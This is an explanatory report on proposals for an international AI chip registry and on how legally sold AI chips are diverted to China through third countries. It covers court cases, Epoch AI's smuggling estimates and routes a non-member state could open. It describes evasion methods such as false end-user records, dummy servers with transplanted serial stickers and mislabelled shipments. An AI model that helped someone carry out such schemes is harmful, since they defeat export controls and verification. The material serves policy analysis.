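# States That Stay Outside a Universal AI Chip Registry

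## What a chip registry records and what staying outside it means

A chip registry is a record of AI chips, the specialised processors companies use to train and run AI systems. It lists each chip's identity, owner and location, and the owner updates the entry whenever the chip changes hands. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed an international registry as groundwork for agreements to limit AI development, because nobody can check such a limit without knowing where the chips are. No international registry exists yet. The proposals work best if every country takes part, but some may decline. How much their absence matters depends on what the registry contains and what those countries do with chips.

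### The chips and who can make them

AI chips are usually measured against the H100, a data-centre processor from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs each second, doubled because each step counts as two operations, then multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 495 × 2 × 16, or 15,840. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity from any chips, so forty chips rated at 7,920 each make twenty H100-equivalents.

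Training a large AI model takes thousands of such chips, partly because one chip cannot hold the whole model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that developers split a large model's weights, the numbers that make it up, across many chips that work in step. One chip would also be too slow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimates that a single H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 32 years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly twenty times as many operations, which ten thousand H100s at the same speed would perform in a little over three weeks.

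Few countries could make these chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list. He placed the AI chip firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and thought the concentration unlikely to change for the foreseeable future.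 A year later, Scher and colleagues added the caveat that China's own supply chain now produces some notable AI chips.

A registry depends on nearly all advanced chips coming from a handful of factories, so that officials can record them as they leave instead of having to find them later.

### The working parts

A chip registry first records each chip's identity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that manufacturers put a unique physical identifier on each chip during production, and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Serial numbers alone would be a start, but a cheat can copy or remove them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a possible improvement, which is to use circuits that derive a fingerprint from tiny random variations in the silicon. Researchers have not yet settled how secure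 and practical these circuits would be.

Next, the owner declares the chip and the site that houses it. When the chip is sold, both seller and buyer should confirm the transfer, since a seller who could record it alone might report a fake sale and keep the hardware. Belfield would add a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Periodic updates then catch anything the transfer notices missed, and the entry closes when the chip's destruction is certified. Without certification, an owner could report chips as broken, then repair them and run them unrecorded.

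Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on a list of data centres instead of tracking chips. Advances in distributed training, where separate sites cooperate on one model, will let many small data centres act as one large one, and a hidden site may be hard to detect. They propose locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then keeping them under watch. Ansari compares the result to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping inspectors use to follow uranium and plutonium between facilities. Ansari also considers registry systems feasible in the near term, with engineering still to do but no fundamental research.

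The early proposals differ in how much they add to the record. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, chips save periodic snapshots of the model they are training and inspectors examine the snapshots on a sample of chips, so the inspectors must first know which chips exist. Belfield proposes four phases. The first is a minimal registry, for which reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough. The second adds chain of custody and random audits, the third adds security features built into the chips, and in the fourth the participating states withhold advanced chips from states that stay out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies mainly on producers, who would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body.

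### MIRI's draft as a worked case

MIRI's draft is more specific than any of these. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and it bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The registry provisions, in Article V, apply to any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner networks them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

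Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must gather its clusters into declared facilities and file a list of them with a Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The list gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and the technical body must approve the move. For shipments abroad, both the sending and receiving members coordinate with the technical body on routing, custody and receipt. Broken or surplus chips are treated as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction.

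The threshold of 16 is a compromise between the number of chips that could do harm and the number that inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues' estimates in the table assume that the chips run at half their peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | When authorities would have registered clusters of this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
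| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

The last column seems inconsistent with the text of the draft. Article V sets a deadline of 120 days for every cluster above 16, while the appendix these figures come from allows two years for the smallest. The appendix looks more realistic, and under it even full members would have incomplete lists for some time.

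A second gap is that chips in groups of 16 or fewer stay off the list, and members need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone buys enough of them to build a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every such chip and sale because they expected few chips to remain unregistered once the clusters were recorded. Article VI is stricter about new chips, which are monitored from fabrication until they are in a declared cluster. The draft therefore comes close to a universal registry only for new chips.

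### Why export controls are a different thing

MIRI writes that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist, and events in 2026 have not changed that. In April, Ansari described international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. In August, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) named the Council of Europe's framework convention as the only binding international treaty on AI, and that convention does not create a chip registry.

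Governments do operate export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and several allies have joined in. The newest rules come from the United States alone. They cover chip shipments and remote computing access in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), a December report from Bureaucracy Times, a minor outlet.

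A chip registry must record where each chip is now, whoever bought it, whereas export controls govern who may buy it. Officials who administer export controls know rather little about a chip after its sale, because it may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to an interview with the analyst Jacob Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American investigators use trade data, tips, intelligence and occasional visits to buyers, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips. The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in Congress at the end of October 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

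In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) separate three things an enforcer may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and for what. A registry is good for verifying location but only partly helps identify the user, since it lists owners and an owner may rent the chip to somebody else. It doesn't show what the chip is used for. A cluster could be in the building its owner declared and still be running a forbidden training job, which is why MIRI's draft has a separate article on inspectors, cameras and power measurements at the declared sites.

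A government can impose export controls on its own sellers without the consent of the buyer's government, but a registry needs the consent of the state where the chips are, because someone there has to file the declarations and admit the inspectors.

### Who might stay outside

A non-member, or holdout, is a state that has not given that consent. It files no lists, gives no notice of transfers and receives no inspectors. Holdouts can differ a good deal, and one country can fill several of the roles below.

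Some states outside the registry would be buyers that want chips for their own data centres. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent having their access depend on rules they do not yet have. No such registry exists, so neither has refused to join one. Under MIRI's draft, a buyer outside the registry would face a presumption of denial, meaning the technical body would turn down a sale unless there was a special reason to allow it.

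A transit state may own hardly any AI chips. It matters because its ports, warehouses and trading companies handle goods bound for somewhere else. If it is outside the agreement, its customs service doesn't have to tell the registry which chips enter and leave. The trade may still leave traces, and Ansari cites work that uses ordinary customs statistics to identify countries that act as intermediaries for semiconductors.

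A chip producer outside the agreement would be more serious, because it could make chips that were never entered in the registry. Taiwan is the obvious case, but it also shows that a place can take part in an agreement without legally joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

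Other holdouts might sell remote access to their data centres, letting customers anywhere use the chips over a network. Some of these customers could be people whose own governments forbid the work they plan to do. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

The last kind of outsider is a former member. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording that follows older arms-control treaties. During those months, the state must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A government that has just decided the agreement is against its interests may well resist this, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. North Korea left the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Dropping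 the exit clause would also cause problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments are likely to revise their view of AI faster than their view of most subjects, and that an agreement which leaves them too little sovereignty makes violations more likely.

A state that stays outside the registry breaks no promise under it, just as India, Pakistan and Israel broke none under the NPT when they built nuclear weapons without signing it. A member that signs and then hides a cluster does break its promise, and under MIRI's draft the other members can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. They have no such right against a non-member. Private people in a non-member state may still be breaking American law, for instance by re-exporting American chips against the terms of their licence, but the local police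 may have no reason to pursue it.

A covert programme (a hidden project that breaks the agreement's limits) could develop in a member or a non-member state. In a member state, inspectors can compare the declared list of chips with the racks, and a missing chip is evidence of a violation. The registry's last record of a chip in a non-member state may be its shipment there.

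## How legally sold chips are diverted through third countries today

American officials already lose track of chips through diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a user or place the sale did not allow. For example, a manufacturer sells AI servers to a firm in Singapore or Malaysia, a sale that generally needed no US licence until November 2026, and months later the servers are in China, where US rules forbid them. A registry would have to deal with the same warehouses and freight companies. Court papers and customs statements describe the route in some detail, but most of that detail comes from prosecutors, and no trial has tested it.

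### The route, one handover at a time

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the fullest account. It announced charges in March 2026 against three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company and a manager in its Taiwan office told executives of a South-East Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers fitted with restricted Nvidia chips for customers in China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records that named Company-1 as the end user, so the records of who would use the servers came from the people who wanted the sale.

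Prosecutors in Singapore allege similar lies. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports charges that executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. The controller of another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would hold its servers and lease them to others. That claim would have been useful because a leasing company can easily explain owning more servers than it needs. Some buyers may not have to lie to the manufacturer. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that a lawyer advising firms in the region considered it relatively easy for Chinese companies to obtain restricted chips by setting up local subsidiaries.

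Even when an invoice is honest, the chip may not be in the country where the buyer was billed. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), a Singaporean minister told parliament in early 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than one per cent of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to businesses there never entered the country, so a regulator relying on invoices would have greatly overcounted the chips in Singapore.

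The Super Micro servers were often assembled in the United States, then went to the company's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1 in South-East Asia. The records of deliveries to Company-1 could be accurate, since the servers did arrive. A careful seller would also check whether the buyer had anywhere to run them, and Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have wondered about that. They held up shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment. The co-founder and the Taiwan manager allegedly got the holds lifted. The manager also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space.

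The servers then left for China. According to the indictment, Company-1 used a logistics company to repackage them in unmarked boxes, and brokers dealt with the buyers. The main record at this stage is a customs declaration, which the shipper fills in. Malaysian customs officers have twice in 2026 found AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport declared as computer or electric components. Officers catch a false declaration only if they open the box, and they can open only a few of the boxes that pass through.

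Inspectors can look for the chips afterwards, as they did in the Super Micro case. Before an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. Some of the dummies were used again for a US Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list could have found no mismatch. A registry that relied on printed serial numbers would be vulnerable to the same trick.

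Because selling these chips is not illegal in China, purchases there can be openly documented. Chinese universities and research institutes publish procurement contracts, and C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, read those from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in them, worth about $1.7 million. Many were part of large orders covering numerous products and vendors, which would make them hard for American regulators to spot.

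### What has been proved

Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun was a contractor, described in the indictment as a broker and "fixer". The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant, the Taiwan manager, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

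The $2.5 billion figure usually attached to this case is roughly what Company-1 paid for servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that about $510 million worth of servers was shipped to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there, which would put the diverted amount at no less than half of the $2.5 billion. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how much was diverted.

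Singapore's case is about fraud. In November 2026 police brought 41 charges against the director of a company called Superphi, who was also chief operating officer of a second firm, over 917 servers that the two companies had bought from Aperia International in 41 purchases. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's false statements to its suppliers. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies in the wider case, and AsiaOne reports no convictions. The authorities said in 2025 that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone to Malaysia, with the final destination unknown. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's H100 servers usually do, the 917 would contain about 7,300. A court could convict every defendant of lying to the suppliers, or of profiting from the lies, without deciding where the servers went.

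The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Singapore's home affairs minister said had not come from another government. Nothing in the suppliers' paperwork or the customs records had prompted the investigation.

The Malaysian seizures have produced physical evidence but no convictions. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, without the permit Malaysian law requires. The airport's customs director linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including a June shipment of 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes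 AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The director would not name the country of origin or the destination, so it is only a guess that the servers were heading for China.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, is the largest unproven case of suspected chip diversion. Press investigators found that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips in Megaspeed's servers across its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some may be in storage or in transit. A letter from Senator Cotton's office to the US government cites a report that American officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The letter treats this as suspicious, along with near-empty offices in Malaysia and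 Singapore, but boxed chips would also explain some of the gap if Nvidia counted only installed machines.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Anyone selling a listed company goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, and applications to supply these seven face a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. A committee of officials from several departments decides whether to list a company, and the bar is much lower than in a criminal trial.

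Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local laws on shipping advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has also announced an audit of its stock to account for every restricted chip. A credible audit would be the quickest way to settle the question of the 50,000 chips.

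Suspicion has grown since the listing. Two Chinese firms installed chips from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The founder's link to the building does not show that these restricted chips came from Megaspeed's stock. A record tying a particular machine to a particular sale would be better evidence. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has produced such a record for a server with banned chips found in Shanghai, which it had originally shipped to Malaysia.

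### How many chips have gone

The most thorough estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China and about 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

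Epoch AI's researchers estimated the quantity of diverted chips in two ways and blended the results. The first method follows chips out of legitimate supply chains. They listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, left out attempts known to have failed, and converted each remaining case into H100-equivalents. The total is about 282,000, roughly a quarter of the capacity that China bought legally or made itself. The table groups the cases by type of evidence.

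| Alleged source of diverted chips | H100-equivalents | What the allegation rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | about 141,000 | US indictment, and one guilty plea since the estimate |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | Press comparison of imports with Nvidia's count; no reported charges |
| Aperia Group | about 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | about 5,600 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
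| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Seven smaller cases | about 11,000 | Indictments and press investigations |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the total. To allow for doubts about both, the researchers assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips did. They also cut the whole list by about a fifth, on average, for false or exaggerated reports, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling.

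The estimate depends heavily on what share of all smuggling the known cases represent. A rough calculation with middle values counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Cutting this by a fifth leaves about 150,000. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is around 610,000, not far above the 530,000 that Epoch AI's simulations give for this method. If they are a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are four-fifths, it is 190,000.

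Nobody knows the real detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median of 25 per cent draws on estimates that investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI reasons that chip smuggling is easier to uncover than drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier sales. This argument by analogy is plausible, but the range is very wide, at 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 in a footnote. Some cases will also surface late. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the matter public.

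The second method starts from the Chinese black market, where reporters had counted dozens of vendors offering restricted chips and asked some how many they sold. The researchers assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each usually selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They then added an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end comes from multiplying two uncertain numbers, and a few very large dealers could make the true figure much higher or lower.

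Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two sets of simulations narrows the range and raises the median above what a reader might expect from 530,000 and 700,000 alone. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent, but the methods share some cases, and the black market that reporters saw in 2025 probably included servers from the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, although its interval implies about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

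Two earlier estimates provide little independent support for Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk's figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch AI took much of its black-market method from the think tank too, so an error in the original vendor figures would affect all three estimates. It seems safe to say that the total is in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but the median of 660,000 is much less certain.

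#### What trade statistics add

Customs data provide evidence that does not depend on prosecutors or reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to another Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference, because a smuggler has to lie to Malaysian customs but has little reason to lie to customs in China, where the goods are not contraband.

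Other explanations are possible. Countries' statistics on the same trade often disagree, partly because importers tend to record where goods were made and exporters record where they think the goods are going. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. The category also includes servers without AI chips. Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which is about right.

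If the whole two-year gap were smuggled AI servers with the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, so it is plausible that Malaysia was a major route and that others existed. The gap is also small compared with legitimate trade. The Economist found that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025 alone, which is more than the gap, so nobody could have identified the diverted chips from import totals.

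C4ADS (2026) searched South-East Asian trade records and found 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1 per cent of Company-1's purchases. The average was $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, and a competent smuggler would not name them. The findings are therefore much better evidence of which countries the chips pass through than of how many chips are diverted.

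### What governments did about it

Malaysia acted first, under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). From July 2025 Malaysia required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through the country. The 30 servers seized in October had no such permit.

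The permit covers only chips leaving the country. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, as Teoh (2026) explains in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, so officials have no list of licensed arrivals to compare with departures. As a result, the trade ministry was asking the customs service in November 2026 whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left. The minister had already said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry clarified that visits to data centres where the company was a tenant were routine and had not cleared it of anything.

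The governments have not always helped one another. Singapore said in November that it had received only limited information or assistance from the United States during its 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister said his country would cooperate with a formal request about Megaspeed, but that neither Singapore nor the United States had made one. The seller's records, the warehouse and the suspects were in different countries, and each government could see only part of the route.

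Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the United States also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers transfers within those countries, and the Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion. The rule restricts some renting of computing power to Chinese companies as well. It formally abolishes most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

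A licence requirement means that a government official checks the buyer's claims before the first sale, which previously only the seller had to do. The official can refuse a sale based on intelligence that a manufacturer's compliance staff would never see. But an applicant can name a false end user on a licence application as easily as on a purchase form, and the licence does not show where a chip is a year later. The rule also exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. This exemption saves American cloud companies considerable delay, but it also gives smugglers a reason to fake a buyer's ownership.

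The rule affected Malaysia's data-centre industry before Washington issued it. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while lenders waited to see what the US government would do.

### Whether the routes are moving

Smugglers had several routes before these rules. C4ADS's 50 shipments went through three countries over the same period. In separate work with the New York Times, C4ADS identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import from Taiwan servers marked as containing restricted chips, and to send similar hardware onward. American prosecutors have charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian supplier for shipment to China through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). In a Florida case, they have charged four people living in the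 United States over exports to China (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

Evidence that enforcement in one country has pushed traffic into another is thinner. According to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down in the summer of 2025. The crackdown may have deterred diversion, or the company may just have had trouble doing business under scrutiny. The airport seizures show that smugglers were still using Malaysia a year after the permit rule, now as a stopover for servers moving from one Asian country to another. Customs officers caught the syndicate's shipments in June and October, but nobody knows how many other shipments got through, which is also why Epoch AI's range is so wide.

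Demand may affect the volume of smuggling as much as enforcement does. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, and attributes part of the rise to the temporary US ban on H20 sales. The US lifted that ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and it is unclear whether the black market shrank or recovered.

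The five-country rule is less than three weeks old, too recent for trade figures to show any response. It gives smugglers an obvious reason to use other countries. India and Vietnam, two of the three countries in C4ADS's shipment records, are not among the five, although the rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. A shift would probably appear first as an unexplained rise in server imports to a country with few data centres.

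## How one non-member reopens the route under a registry

Diverters profit today because nobody tracks a chip after its sale. A registry joined by every state would largely remove that advantage. If one state stayed out but was still allowed to buy chips, much of the advantage would return, and the damage would reach well beyond that state's territory.

### What full membership gives inspectors

Suppose that every state is a member, producers enter each chip in the registry as it leaves the factory, and owners report every transfer. An entry can then close only with a certificate that the chip has been destroyed, so every working chip has a current entry. An inspector who finds a chip with no entry, or one whose entry names a different building, has found a breach, even without knowing who moved the chip or why.

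Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also point out that if members track every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones could be added. That search would be large. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips would gradually fail without being replaced, so even a registry that began with poor information would improve each year.

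They assume that members refuse to sell chips to outsiders. The rest of this section instead covers the case where one non-member may lawfully buy them.

### Where the record ends

If one state stays outside the registry, a chip's entry can also close by export. The last line names a company in the non-member and a date of arrival. After that, nobody there has a duty to report a resale, a theft or a scrapping. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying the disposal of obsolete chips among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clean technical answer. International inspectors have no right to attempt that verification in a non-member.

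An unregistered chip may therefore have an innocent history. A small firm in a member state might buy a used server from a dealer who got it from the non-member. The firm has perhaps broken an import rule, but it is not running a covert programme. Missing chips also become easier to explain. If a data centre holds fewer chips than it once did, its operator can produce papers recording their export to the non-member, and nobody can go there to check.

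The excuse that a chip came from the non-member covers fewer chips when inspectors can identify each chip reliably. If every chip has a fingerprint that nobody can copy or remove, the excuse works only for chips whose last registry entry is an export to the non-member. A chip that never went there is still proof of a breach. If inspectors have only printed serial numbers, a cheat can strip the number from any chip and claim that it came from the non-member. Inspectors in any country then couldn't rule out that claim for an unregistered chip of a model the non-member has imported.

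Unclear chip histories are a problem because inspections are limited. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs credible information and the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Each member state can receive at most 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. Suppose investigators find five hidden clusters in one state in a year, all of them covert programmes. They can inspect every one. If there are also 95 clusters of second-hand chips with unclear but harmless histories, 20 inspections chosen at random would reach, on average, one of the five. Investigators would choose better than that, but they would need other intelligence, which the registry was meant to make them less dependent on.

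MIRI, in a post on states outside its proposed agreement, adds that even harmless non-members must be monitored, which is costly. The cost is hardest on small countries, which have less intelligence capacity of their own, and may discourage them from joining.

### Three routes

#### Resale by a buyer

A cloud company in the non-member orders 1,000 chips from a producer in a member state. The technical body approves the sale, and the registry accurately shows the chips leaving the factory and reaching the buyer. The company installs 900 and sells 100 to a trading firm across town, which does not have to notify anyone. The trading firm repacks them and finds a customer, perhaps in a member state where the technical body would not have approved the purchase. When the producer's auditor visits a year later, the company says that the 100 chips failed and were scrapped.

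Diverting chips through a non-member is easier than the scheme prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, where the defendants allegedly needed warehouses of dummy servers because people were coming to count the stock. A producer could and should write a right of inspection into its sales contract, but the check would then depend on the seller's diligence, as it does now. The MIRI draft encourages members to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work in non-member countries but does not oblige them to.

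#### Transit without inspection

A non-member transit state is a limited problem for shipments between two members, because the receiving member knows what is coming and notices if chips disappear in the non-member's port. A thief might delay discovery by sending on boxes of dummies, but only until someone opens them. The members could also choose another port.

The transit state does more harm with chips that have already left the registry's records. The 100 chips from the trading firm, for example, reach a free-trade zone described as computer parts, and nobody opens the boxes. A freight forwarder issues a new invoice with a different shipper and country of origin, and the chips leave for their real destination. Malaysian customs officers uncovered shipments like this in 2026 because they looked inside. Where officers do not look, they seize nothing, so there is no sign that the trade exists.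 A country can serve as a transit point without importing any chips for its own use.

#### Out and back

The last route suits a member government that wants a covert programme. If it took chips from a declared data centre, inspectors would notice they were missing. So it arranges for the operator to openly sell a batch of older chips to a company in the non-member. Inspectors see the chips leave, and the member's next register correctly omits them. The buyer is a front company that ships the chips back as computer components. The member's customs service lets them through, and they go into an undeclared building, while the racks at every declared site still match the register.

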